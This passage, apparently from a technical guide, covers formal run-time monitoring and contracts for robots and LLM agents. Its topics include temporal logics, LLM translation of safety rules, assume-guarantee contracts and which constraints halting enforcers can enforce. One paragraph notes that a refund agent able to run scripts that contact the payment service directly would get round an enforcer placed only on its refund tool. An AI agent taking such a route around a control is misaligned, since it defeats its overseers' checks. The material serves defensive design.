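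The author also has to decide when the monitor calculates each output. By default, RTLola calculates an output only when all the inputs it needs arrive together. If the camera and the supervisor's terminal send separate messages, a detection that arrives alone triggers no calculation, and the monitor misses it. The author can instead have the monitor recalculate whenever any input arrives, using the last known value of the others (a "hold" in RTLola). But a held "clear" report stays true, so keep_slow becomes false after the next person leaves the camera's view, even without a new report from the supervisor. The program that feeds the monitor should therefore send all three values together and set "clear" to true only when a new report arrives.

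RTLola is best suited to counts, rates and averages. In one of Schwenger's examples, a sensor should deliver ten readings a second. Once a second, the monitor counts the readings from the past minute and reports a fault if there are fewer than 590 or more than 610. The monitor has to run on its own clock, because one that ran only when a reading arrived would never detect a dead sensor. For the first minute, before a full count is available, Schwenger supplies a default of 600, which prevents a false alarm at start-up but hides a sensor that was dead from the beginning. RTLola rejects such a moving window unless its output runs at a fixed rate, since otherwise the monitor might have to store every reading. These restrictions allow the monitor's memory needs to be calculated in advance. Schwenger's compilers then turn the specification into hardware or software.

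### Rules that name the response

A temporal formula defines violations, but another part of the system has to handle the response. Trigger-condition-action rules specify both. Each rule names an event, a condition to check when it occurs and an action to take if the condition holds. *Rule-based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (Adam, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) presents such a language for robots. The developer writes the safety rules separately from the main program, in terms of externally observable behaviour, and attaches a corrective action to each. A rule can also require a condition to last for a set time, such as a speed above the maximum for two seconds. The language works with ROS, a widely used robot software framework, and in experiments it enforced safety behaviour in existing robot software. Its designers hoped that an isolated and readable set of rules would make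 certification easier. AgentSpec, a rule language for software agents, has a similar structure.

In a generic notation, the warehouse rule takes two lines:

| When | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects a person | Slow mode is off | Switch slow mode on |
| A supervisor reports the area clear | No person is in view | Switch slow mode off |

A warehouse manager can read this table, and a programmer can implement it in an afternoon. However, neither rule requires the robot to stay slow between the two events. It stays slow only if no other part of the software changes the mode. If a route planner switches slow mode off to save time, neither rule applies because neither event has occurred, but a monitor for the past-time formula would report a violation at the next step. Rules can also conflict, for example if another rule requires the robot to hurry to its charger when the battery is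 low. Teams can use trigger rules to choose the response and a temporal formula to check that the response has the intended effect.

| Language | Suitable for | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Order of events | After a detection, slow mode until a clear report | Counts steps, not seconds |
| Past-time LTL | What must already have happened when the system acts | Slow if a person has appeared since the last clear report | Awkward for duties that an event creates for the future |
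| MTL | Deadlines and durations | Slow within 1.8 s of a detection | Needs reliable time stamps |
| STL | Measured quantities, with a margin | Distance stays above the stopping distance | The margin covers only the samples and can mix units |
| First-order temporal logic | Records that must match | Approval for the same order and amount | Memory can grow with the number of records |
| RTLola | Counts, sums, rates and sensor health | At least 590 readings a minute | The author must choose timing and defaults |
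| Trigger-condition-action rules | Choosing the response | Switch slow mode on when a person appears | What must hold between events remains implicit |

### Structured English

Many people who know the hazards cannot write temporal logic. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write in restricted English and translates the result. A requirement has up to six parts: a scope (such as a mode of operation), a condition, the component, the word "shall", a timing and a response. The warehouse rule would be

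Upon person the robot shall until clear satisfy slow

"Upon person" is the condition, "until clear" is the timing and "satisfy slow" is the response. The rule has no scope because it applies at all times. Each combination of scope, condition and timing has a fixed meaning, so FRET can generate both future-time and past-time formulas from it. FRET also shows the meaning in words and a diagram, and lets the user try the formula on example traces. NASA's tools can pass the formulas to Copilot, a stream language, and generate monitors from it.

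The restricted grammar removes much of the ambiguity of ordinary English, but whoever writes a rule still has to know what the words mean in FRET. "Upon" refers to the moment when the condition becomes true. If a person stands in view for a minute and a clear report arrives after ten seconds, the rule above lets the robot speed up with the person still there. "Whenever" covers every step at which the condition is true. If the timing is left out, FRET defaults to "eventually", which turns a rule meant to hold at all times into a liveness property that a monitor can never find violated.

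### How often people misread formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a research talk on robot planning that opened with a short introduction to LTL. The introduction contained a mistake that both the speaker and an audience with some knowledge of LTL missed. The two researchers who noticed it went on to study, with colleagues, how often people get LTL wrong. The shares of wrong answers in three of their surveys were as follows.

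| Respondents | English into LTL | LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a logic course, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL before | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them in every group. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always", and at least one respondent did this on every writing question in each survey. In the warehouse rule, this mistake gives person → (slow W clear), which applies only if a person is in view at the first step. A robot that starts in an empty aisle satisfies the formula whatever it does later. Many respondents also read U as if it were W. Half of the 2021 students did so when they translated formulas into English, as did nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud.

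Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later found similar errors with new questions. At a symposium on finite-trace temporal logic, 34% of the formulas that experts wrote were wrong. The error rate was 21 to 25% among students who had recently studied the subject and 63 to 66% among novices. The groups did not all answer the same questions, so these figures do not show that the students were better than the experts.

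A rule that is too permissive misses violations, and people may not notice the error until someone gets hurt. An overly strict rule soon draws complaints because it stops the robot from working. *Right or Wrong* (2024), a study of novices who wrote formulas in several logics, found that about 15% of their submissions in temporal and first-order logic were too permissive, compared with about 7% in simpler logics.

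Reviewing a finished formula is also difficult. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether STL specifications for a simple game of capture the flag were valid, meaning that every plan satisfying the specification would win the game. Participants chose between "valid" and two kinds of "invalid", and on average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%.

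Participants tended to approve the specifications. They were more often right than wrong about valid ones but mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss, which is the kind of defect a safety reviewer has to find. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred a version that spelled out the symbols in English, but it did not make their answers significantly more accurate. That version was a line-by-line translation of formulas, so the result does not directly apply to FRET, but it is a reason to test whether readers understand structured English.

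Most of the participants had no training, and judging every possible plan is harder than checking a single trace. Siu and colleagues therefore do not treat 45% as an estimate of how professional reviewers would perform. But they also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as understandable to people, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

### Translation by language models

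A language model can translate a page of safety rules into formulas within seconds. Most of the formulas will probably be well formed, but they may not mean what the rules mean. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations from natural language were semantically correct. These translations were into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, so the result is only indirect evidence about temporal logic. The review also gave its lowest rating for certainty of evidence to seven of its nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

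*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns written safety rules for laboratory robots into running monitors. It expresses each rule as a form with six fields rather than in a temporal logic. The fields are the type of constraint, the substances or objects involved, the robot actions to which it applies, the condition to test, the severity and the response. For hydrochloric acid, the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite" becomes a chemical incompatibility between the two substances. It applies to pouring, transferring and mixing, has high severity and blocks the action if the destination container already holds an incompatible substance. A compiler matches the constraint type to a check that programmers wrote in advance and rejects forms that are incomplete or name unknown substances.

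The team collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, and expanded them to 812 examples by paraphrasing. Five annotators reviewed each one. The researchers then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model and tested it on rules from sources not used in training. Their best version, which added hand-written processing for substance names, scored 79.4 out of 100 at identifying the actions a rule applies to. It reproduced the exact condition for only 23.1% of the rules.

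In simulation, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8% with monitors from the fine-tuned model and 39.5% with monitors from the same model before fine-tuning. This comparison measures the benefit of better translation, not how much safer a monitor makes a robot.

A further test replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. Monitors compiled from the human annotations caught 54 of the unsafe ones. The other 16 needed checks that the six-field form could not express, such as tracking a reaction that gives off heat. Monitors from the best automatic translation caught 41. In this test, therefore, the limits of the language caused more misses (16) than translation errors did (13).

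The catch rate hardly depended on how well the model reproduced the conditions. On a looser measure of agreement, the score for conditions was 87.5% when the test rules came from the same sources as the training rules and 20.4% when they came from new sources. The monitors caught about 58% of the unsafe scenarios in both cases. Yang and colleagues explain that catching unsafe scenarios depends mostly on choosing the right check and the right moment to run it, because the pre-written checks supply the rest. This is encouraging for their design, but it also suggests that the scenarios rarely test the details of a condition, such as an exact temperature limit. All the experiments were in simulation.

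### Checking a translation

A compiler can reject a malformed rule, but it cannot detect a well-formed rule that means the wrong thing. Some of these mistakes are detectable without knowing the rule's intended meaning. A program can test whether an LTL formula is impossible to satisfy, as G red ∧ F ¬red is, because it requires a red light to stay on forever and also to go off. A program can also test whether a formula is true of every trace and therefore constrains nothing.

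To catch other mistakes, the team needs example traces, with verdicts agreed on before anyone writes the formula. The best examples are traces for which a plausible but wrong formula would give the wrong verdict. For the warehouse rule, four traces expose the errors described above.

| Trace | Agreed verdict | Wrong formula that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The aisle is empty at start-up, a person appears later, and the robot drives fast | Violation | "Always" is missing |
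| A person appears, the robot stays slow, and the log ends without a clear report | No violation | U in place of W |
| A second person appears at the moment of a clear report, and the robot speeds up | Violation | The first LTL version of the rule |
| A clear report arrives while the person is still in view, and the robot speeds up at the next step | Violation | A condition that counts only when it becomes true |

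*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a method that automates the search for such traces. PICK starts with several candidate formulas from a language model and adds variants that contain known misconceptions. It then generates traces that satisfy one candidate but not another. A person decides whether each trace fits the original English sentence, and the program discards the candidates that conflict with that decision.

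One of their examples is "The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first". Two candidates are

r ∧ F G ¬r

¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r)

where r means that the light is on. The first requires the light to be on at the start and allows it to be on several times before it goes off for good. The second is correct. A trace in which the light is off, then on once, then off forever separates them, and a person can recognise it as compliant without reading either formula.

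In a user study, people with almost no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 such decisions for problems with three to nine candidates. Making these decisions is a more promising task for a human reviewer than approving a formula. In Greenman and Prasad's surveys, people made far fewer errors matching a formula to a trace than writing a formula, and with PICK the reviewer does not have to read the formula. The method still depends on the reviewer's decisions and on the candidates. If every candidate is wrong, the program may discard them all and report a problem, but a wrong formula can survive if none of the traces reveals its error.

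## Turning constraints into contracts with stated assumptions

A formula can mean exactly what its writers intended and still be impossible to guarantee, as the 0.5 m rule is when people may walk up to a stopped robot. A contract therefore states the assumptions under which the guarantee holds. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers already rely on assumptions but often leave them unstated, so nobody can compare them with the actual properties of the other parts. A company that combines one supplier's scanner with another supplier's brakes may then discover a mismatch only when it assembles the robot. The paper reproduces industry figures from 2008 showing that 63% of integration, test and verification tasks in car development ran late.

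### The assume-guarantee contract

*Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) defines its main terms using sets of behaviours, where each behaviour is a trace. A component M is the set of behaviours it can show, and an environment E is the set of behaviours the component's surroundings can show. A contract C = (A, G) pairs the set A of behaviours that meet the assumption with the set G of behaviours that meet the guarantee.

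| Term | Condition | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| M is a valid implementation | A ∩ M ⊆ G | It keeps 0.5 m away whenever people walk at 1.6 m/s or less |
| E is a valid environment | E ⊆ A | A warehouse where nobody runs |
| C is consistent | A valid implementation exists | The guarantee does not require the robot to stop and keep moving at once |
| C is compatible | A valid environment exists | The assumption does not require people to stay 5 m away and also load the robot by hand |
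| C′ refines C | A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G | C′ allows people to walk at 2 m/s and keeps 0.6 m away |

A component that satisfies a refined contract can replace one that satisfies the original, because it works in every environment the original allows and guarantees at least as much. The refinement condition applies only when both contracts are in a standard form, in which the guarantee G also contains every behaviour that violates the assumption A. Putting a contract into this form does not change which components satisfy it.

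A component need not meet its guarantee once its environment breaks the assumption, so a supplier can make any contract easy to satisfy by assuming more, and a buyer should read the assumptions before the guarantee. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) identifies the extreme case, a contract that assumes the impossible and guarantees nothing. Every other contract refines it, and any component satisfies it.

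Contract writers also have to distinguish assumptions from triggers. A person entering the robot's path triggers a duty to slow down, so that condition belongs inside the guarantee. If a team instead writes "a person is in view" as an assumption about the whole trace, the assumption fails as soon as the aisle is empty, and the contract no longer binds the robot. For the refund agent, a refund request is a trigger, while the correctness of the approval records is an assumption.

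Composition calculates the contract for a system from the contracts of its parts. With both contracts in standard form, Benveniste and colleagues give the result as

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

where ¬ means "all behaviours outside". The second line gives the weakest assumption under which each part, by keeping its own guarantee, helps to meet the other's assumption. Suppose the scanner guarantees to report everyone within 5 m, assuming that its lens is clean. The braking controller guarantees to stop in time, assuming that it hears of everyone within 5 m. The scanner's guarantee covers the controller's assumption, so the combined system needs only a clean lens. If the scanner reported people only within 4 m, the controller's assumption would remain open, and the team would see this on paper before buying either part.

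Conjunction combines two contracts for the same component, such as one for safety and one for battery life. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for calculating with contracts, explains that the component must meet each guarantee whenever that guarantee's own assumption holds. The combined assumption is the union of the two, A₁ ∪ A₂. Benveniste and colleagues call this inadequate in practice when the two contracts concern different variables, because the formula can treat every environment as legal. A team should keep the individual assumptions on record, since the combined one may not rule out any environment.

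### What a monitor can report about a contract

A run-time monitor checks one trace and can report that the assumption is broken, that the guarantee is broken but the assumption is not, or that neither is broken so far. For example, a worker breaks the assumption by running at the robot, and the robot breaks the guarantee if it passes within 0.3 m of a worker who is walking normally.

The order of events complicates this. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* evaluates a finished log by first asking whether the assumption held over the whole trace. Suppose the robot passes too close to a worker at nine o'clock and somebody else runs at noon. A live monitor reports the violation at nine, but the finished log counts as a broken assumption, and the robot appears to be excused. To prevent this, a team can make the guarantee due for as long as the assumption has held up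 to now:

G (H a → g)

Here a is the assumption and g the guarantee at each step, and H means "at every step so far". This version has the opposite weakness, because a single runner at nine o'clock breaks the assumption, and the guarantee then no longer applies for the rest of the day. A practical compromise is to apply H only to the last few seconds, over a window at least as long as the robot needs to stop.

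When the assumption is broken, the robot should still brake to protect the runner, although nobody can promise that it will stop in time.

### The robot's contract in numbers

The earlier threshold of 3.1 m applies to a person who stands still. If people may walk toward the robot, they also cover some distance during the 2.3 s until it stops (τ = 0.3 s of delay and v/a = 2 s of braking). With people approaching at u = 1.6 m/s, a walking speed that engineers also use when they position safety sensors around machines, the threshold becomes

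d = d₀ + vτ + v²/(2a) + u(τ + v/a) = 0.5 + 0.6 + 2.0 + 3.68 = 6.78 m

or about 6.8 m.

| Robot's speed | Threshold, person standing still | Time to stop | Person's approach | Threshold, person approaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.78 m | 0.8 s | 1.28 m | 2.06 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.30 m | 1.3 s | 2.08 m | 3.38 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.08 m | 1.8 s | 2.88 m | 4.96 m |
| 2 m/s | 3.10 m | 2.3 s | 3.68 m | 6.78 m |

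Suppose the robot's scanner detects people only within 5 m. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s when it detects an approaching person, and the person keeps walking, they meet about 1.6 s later, while the robot is still moving at about 0.66 m/s. No controller could stop the robot in time with these brakes, because the scanner detects the person too late.

The team can buy a scanner with a longer range, or it can lower the speed until the threshold is no more than 5 m. Setting d = 5 in the formula and solving for v gives about 1.51 m/s, so a limit of 1.5 m/s is safe. The team could also keep the speed of 2 m/s and assume that people approach at no more than (5 − 3.1)/2.3 = 0.83 m/s. That version of the contract is formally correct, but people walking at an ordinary pace would constantly violate its assumption.

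Assuming a speed limit of 1.5 m/s, the contract guarantees a gap of 0.5 m if the following assumptions hold.

| Assumption | How to check it during operation | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People approach at no more than 1.6 m/s | Track their speed between scans | Brake at once and record the event |
| Nobody first appears closer than 4.96 m | Record the distance at first detection | Brake, and set a lower limit for that aisle |
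| People keep at least 0.5 m from a stopped robot | Measure the gap while standing | Stay stopped |
| The brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² | Measure the deceleration at every stop | Lower the speed limit |
| The brakes take hold within 0.3 s | Compare time stamps | Stop until the delay is normal again |

The second assumption fails wherever shelves hide people. If someone can step out 2 m ahead, the formula allows only about 0.48 m/s. The table also omits the assumption that the scanner detects every person in range. The robot cannot check this with its own scanner because a missed person leaves no trace in the log, so the team needs a second sensor or separate tests.

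Learned detectors need more assumptions of this kind. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) list sensor quality, environmental conditions, delay and shifts away from the training data among the assumptions to state. They also recommend that a detector report "unknown" or "degraded" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful answer as fact. The robot can then respond to "unknown" as if a person were present and slow down.

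### Contracts for the parts of a nuclear-inspection rover

The contract above treats the robot as a single component, but a robot's software usually consists of many programs. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write a contract for each program and combine the results. The approach is for systems built with ROS, in which programs called nodes exchange messages over named channels. In the paper's ROS Contract Language, an engineer lists a node's inputs, outputs and channels and writes its assumptions and guarantees in first-order logic. The paper's tool, Vanda, translates the guarantees into monitors.

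The researchers applied the method to an existing simulation of a rover in a nuclear waste store. The rover should inspect 12 waypoints and return to the entrance if it finds high radiation. They reduced the many nodes in its software to a four-node model.

| Node | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | None | It outputs exactly one estimated position |
| Navigation | It receives exactly one estimated position | It reports arrival when the estimate matches the commanded destination |
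| Radiation sensor | The reading is at least 0 | After an order to inspect, it marks the waypoint as inspected and rates the reading green (below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red (250 and above) |
| Agent | The rating is green, orange or red | It inspects new waypoints, moves on from safe ones and returns to the entrance if the rating is orange or red or no waypoints remain |

To combine the contracts, the researchers follow the messages from node to node. Navigation and the radiation sensor both feed the agent. If their guarantees together imply the agent's assumption, a rule allows the conclusion that the assumptions of the first two nodes eventually lead to the agent's guarantee:

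(exactly one position) ∧ (reading ≥ 0) → F (agent's guarantee)

The F in this derived property sets no deadline, so a rover that waits an hour beside a red waypoint has not yet violated it. Luckcuck and colleagues chose F because they had no precise timing constraints, and they suggest replacing it with real-time limits later in development. The link between sensor and agent also rules out very little, because the agent assumes only that it receives one of the three ratings. A broken sensor that always reads 0 satisfies every contract in the table, since none of them connects the reading to the actual radiation.

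The researchers then checked each node against its contract, using a method that suited the node. They reviewed the localisation code, tested navigation in simulation, model-checked the agent and proved the sensor program correct by hand. The model checking exposed a gap in one translated formula, which required an inspection after each arrival but did not identify the waypoint. A rover that skipped the inspection at waypoint 4 could therefore satisfy the formula by inspecting waypoint 5. The researchers added a version that refers to the agent's record of what it has inspected.

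The navigation tests are less convincing. In 47 runs, the rover stopped an average of 21.4 cm from its goal, and the researchers concluded that it met its contract because this was within their 25 cm tolerance. But the contract's guarantee covers every arrival, and the worst run ended 43 cm away. The reported standard deviation of 4 mm cannot be right either, since the best and worst runs alone imply at least 3.7 cm. The published contract for the radiation sensor also contains a smaller error, of a kind that reviewers of formulas often miss. The reading is at most 0 in the English text but at least 0 in the formula.

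The researchers had to make the agent publish some internal information, such as which waypoint it believed it had reached, before the monitors could run. They then timed the rover's tour with and without monitors and found a negligible difference in the average over 30 runs. In these runs, the rover detected dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and headed for the door.

Vanda generates monitors only for guarantees. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that most assumptions inside the software are another node's guarantee, so monitoring both would repeat the same check. This argument does not apply to assumptions about the outside world, which no node guarantees. If a slippery floor makes the rover miss its waypoint, the monitor reports a broken guarantee, and engineers may search for a fault in working software. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge this limit and list monitors for assumptions as future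 work.

Deriving a property from existing contracts also gives a team only what those contracts imply. For a different rover, an earlier project had started from the requirement that the battery never run out and verified it. The new method derived only that the rover recharges fully when required. A team with a specific safety goal still has to check that the derived property is strong enough.

### Contracts among road users

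One team can adjust all the contracts inside its rover, but a car shares the road with strangers, so each driver's contract has to assume that the others keep theirs. In *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*, Arechiga (2019) wrote contracts for car control software that ensure no collisions occur if all traffic participants follow them. Because the contracts are in STL, they can also be used to evaluate driving software. Arechiga reports preliminary evidence that they are no more restrictive than existing guidelines for safe human driving.

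Such contracts have to avoid circular excuses. If each of two drivers must behave safely only while the other does, both could break the rules at the same moment and blame each other. The usual remedy is to require each driver to keep their guarantee at every step if the other has kept theirs through the previous step. A driver who breaks the rules first is then at fault, even if the other breaks them at the same moment.

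Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known proposal for rules of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. It covers following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and the duty to avoid a crash when a car can do so without causing another. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

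d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. During its response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a_acc, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first three terms give the rear car's stopping distance in the worst case, as in the warehouse formula, and the last subtracts the distance that the front car still travels while it brakes.

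Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m. If the gap falls below this distance, for example because another car cuts in, the rear car must brake as the formula assumes.

The values of these constants largely determine the result. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, addresses the assumptions behind RSS and similar safety models. It lists the properties of other road users, such as speed, acceleration, braking, heading and response time, about which a developer must make reasonable assumptions in common traffic situations. It does not prescribe the values, so two cars that follow the standard can keep different distances, and a reviewer has to ask which values were used.

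The main criticism of RSS concerns the same constants. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast argued that braking depends on conditions a car has only imperfect information about, such as the road surface and slope. If the rear car in the example can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet patch while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the safe distance grows from 43 to 62 m. Assuming the worst case everywhere would require impractically large gaps, and in some situations no setting guarantees safety. An ordinary accident can also break the assumptions. A front car that hits a stationary truck decelerates far harder than b_max, and if it stopped instantly, the rear car would need a gap of 68 m.

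Weast worked for Intel, which then owned Mobileye. In reply to the criticism, the same paper proposes dividing operating conditions into many small domains, such as a dry level road or a wet slope, each with its own constants. The proof then holds within a domain as long as the car has identified that domain correctly. This allows shorter gaps on good roads, but the car has to notice in time when the domain changes. The criticism therefore leaves the mathematics of RSS intact, and the difficulty becomes recognising road conditions, where the car has some probability of error.

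### Components that negotiate guarantees during operation

Fixed contracts are awkward when systems are first connected in the field, as when a farmer couples a tractor to a baler from another manufacturer. Schneider and Trapp of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for such cases. A ConSert lists several guarantees a component can give, each with a level of confidence. Boolean conditions link each guarantee to demands on other components and to facts the component can check itself. Engineers prepare and review all these combinations in advance, so during operation the systems only have to determine which conditions hold.

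The warehouse robot could carry a certificate with three guarantees, each for a different robot speed. Under all three, the robot keeps the 0.5 m gap from people who walk at up to 1.6 m/s.

| Guaranteed up to | Demand on other components | Check by the robot itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | A ceiling camera reports everyone within 6.8 m in time | The brakes passed their last test |
| 1.5 m/s | None | The brakes passed, and the scanner sees 5 m |
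| 0.5 m/s | None | The brakes passed, and the scanner sees 2.1 m |

When the robot enters an aisle, the camera there sends the robot its guarantees. The robot compares these with its demands and selects the highest speed whose conditions all hold. It drives at 1.5 m/s in an aisle without a camera and at 0.5 m/s with a dirty scanner. If the conditions for every speed fail, it stays where it is.

The transitions between rows need as much care as the rows themselves. If the robot takes one second without a message to notice that the camera has failed, it and an approaching person come 3.6 m closer in that time. The certificate must therefore limit the time between messages, and the threshold for 2 m/s must allow for this delay. A component that wrongly announces a guarantee also remains a danger, because the negotiation checks only whether the guarantees are compatible.

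### Finding contracts that conflict

Two contracts can each be reasonable and still require conflicting actions. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can find such conflicts before the system runs. For example, two of the published guarantees of the rover's agent conflict when the rover is at a waypoint it has not yet inspected and the rating is orange or red. The second guarantee requires the agent to order an inspection, while the third requires it to send the rover to the entrance.

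| Formula given to the solver | Result |
|---|---|
| The rover is at waypoint 4, has not inspected it, and the rating is red | Satisfiable |
| The same, with the second guarantee | Satisfiable only with the command "inspect 4" |
| The same, with the third guarantee | Satisfiable only with the command "move to the entrance" |
| The same, with both guarantees | Unsatisfiable |

If radiation is dangerous when an inspection is due, the two guarantees require different commands. The agent gives only one command at a time, so a monitor checking both guarantees would report a violation whatever the agent did. Luckcuck and colleagues resolved this conflict in the formulas for the model checker by requiring inspection only when there is no dangerous radiation, but the contract itself lacks this exception.

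The third guarantee also requires the rover to return to the entrance if no waypoint i + 1 exists, but the formula wrongly applies this to every number i instead of only the rover's current waypoint. There is never a waypoint 13, so for i = 12 the formula requires the rover to go back to the entrance from the beginning of the mission. The generated monitor omits this part of the guarantee, so running the rover would not have revealed the error. A solver would find it if used to check whether the rover may ever inspect anything.

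The first row of the table is essential. If an engineer checks only whether the two guarantees can hold together, the solver can satisfy both with a trace in which the rating is always green. The engineer also has to add the situation that triggers both duties and confirm that the assumptions allow it. Rules about time need the same check. Suppose the refund agent must issue a refund as its next action after every justified complaint, and every refund above $200 needs an approval requested after the complaint. Both rules can hold in a log that contains only small complaints. They conflict after a justified $240 complaint, because the agent would have to request approval before issuing the refund, but the refund must be its next action. For finite traces, a program can detect this conflict by translating the rules and the situation into automata, combining them and searching for a path that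 all of them accept.

Checking every pair of rules is a good start, but some conflicts appear only among three or more. If a robot can only turn left, turn right or stop, any two of these actions can be forbidden together, but forbidding all three leaves it with nothing to do. Solvers can check the whole set at once and often identify a small group of rules that cannot all be satisfied. People then have to decide which rule to relax. ContrAgent, a supervisor for software agents, includes such an analysis of its contract library. Zheng and colleagues call for satisfiability checks on every contract that a language model generates.

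A satisfiable set of contracts may still be impossible to implement. The solver looks for a single trace that satisfies the contracts, and it can choose what people do as well as what the robot does, whereas a real component cannot constrain its environment. For example, "Slow mode is on for one second before anyone comes into view" is satisfiable because the robot could happen to slow down at the right moment. To guarantee it, the robot would have to drive slowly all the time or know in advance when someone will appear.

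## Deciding which constraints can be monitored and which can be enforced

Before building a monitor or an enforcer, a team should find out whether a finite trace can show that a constraint is broken, and whether the enforcer can prevent the violation with the actions it controls. The answers can differ. For example, a monitor can detect that the refund agent has missed its 48-hour deadline for answering a complaint, but an enforcer that can only block tool calls cannot make the agent answer.

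### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

Leucker and Schallhart recommend three verdicts for a monitor. It reports "true" if every infinite continuation of the execution so far satisfies the constraint, "false" if no continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. True and false are final, and whether a monitor can ever reach them depends on the constraint.

| Constraint | Can the verdict become true? | Can it become false? |
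|---|---|---|
| The robot always stays 0.5 m away from people | No | Yes, when it comes closer |
| The robot reaches its charger at some point | Yes, when it arrives | No |
| On order 17, no refund above $200 goes out before an approval | Yes, when the approval arrives | Yes, when the refund goes out first |
| Every complaint eventually receives an answer | No | No |

A monitor's verdict on the last constraint, G (complaint → F answer), is inconclusive after every finite trace. The agent may still answer every pending and future complaint, which would satisfy the formula, or a new complaint may arrive and stay unanswered forever, which would violate it.

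A constraint is monitorable if every finite trace has some finite continuation after which the verdict is final, either true or false. All safety properties are monitorable. If some continuation of the current trace violates the property, the verdict becomes false after finitely many steps of that continuation. If no continuation violates it, the verdict is already true.

A constraint can count as monitorable even if a monitor cannot detect some of its violations. One example is the combined constraint "never refund before approval, and never stop closing cases". It counts as monitorable because an unapproved refund could follow any trace, so the verdict "false" is always possible. But if the agent stops closing cases without breaking the refund rule, the monitor's verdict will stay inconclusive forever. A team should split such a constraint into its parts and examine each one separately.

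A four-valued refinement divides "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the trace would satisfy the constraint if it ended now. For the complaint rule, the verdict is presumably false while a complaint is open and presumably true otherwise. This is useful in an end-of-day report but is a poor trigger for an intervention, because every new complaint makes the verdict presumably false, even if the agent is about to answer it.

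### Enforcers that can only halt the system

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that observe each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if the step would violate a policy. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems belong to this class. Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties. The proof rests on three limits of such a mechanism:

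1. It observes a single execution, so the policy has to judge each execution on its own. A ban on leaking secrets does not fit, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different.
2. The program may stop at any moment, so the mechanism cannot let an unacceptable trace pass in the hope that later steps will repair it. If P̂ is the test that the mechanism applies to a trace, then ¬P̂(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬P̂(τσ) for every finite trace τ.
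3. It has to reject a bad execution after finitely many steps, so ¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬P̂(σᵢ), where σᵢ is again the first i steps of σ.

Together, these conditions mean that every violating execution has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property. Schneider illustrates the limit with a service provider that has accepted a payment. The mechanism can block every action by the provider except delivering the service, but it cannot make the provider deliver, because a provider that stops takes no further step that the mechanism could reject.

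The converse of the theorem is false, since a halting mechanism cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider compares two limits on how long a user may wait for a resource. The mechanism can enforce a limit counted in execution steps by halting the program before it exceeds the limit, but it cannot enforce a limit in seconds because time keeps passing after the program halts. For the same reason, it cannot enforce the 48-hour deadline for complaints, although that deadline is a safety property.

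Schneider also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the mechanism or bypass it. A rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one. If the refund agent can also run scripts that contact the payment service directly, an enforcer on the refund tool alone does not enforce the refund limit.

### Soundness and transparency

A good enforcer must be sound and transparent. It is sound if every trace it lets through satisfies the constraint, and transparent if it does not interfere with a system whose own trace already satisfies the constraint. Both requirements are needed because an enforcer could be sound just by blocking everything, or transparent just by never intervening.

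Both requirements refer to the constraint as written. If a rule is so strict that the warehouse robot cannot work beside a packing table, even a perfectly transparent enforcer will keep the robot away from it.

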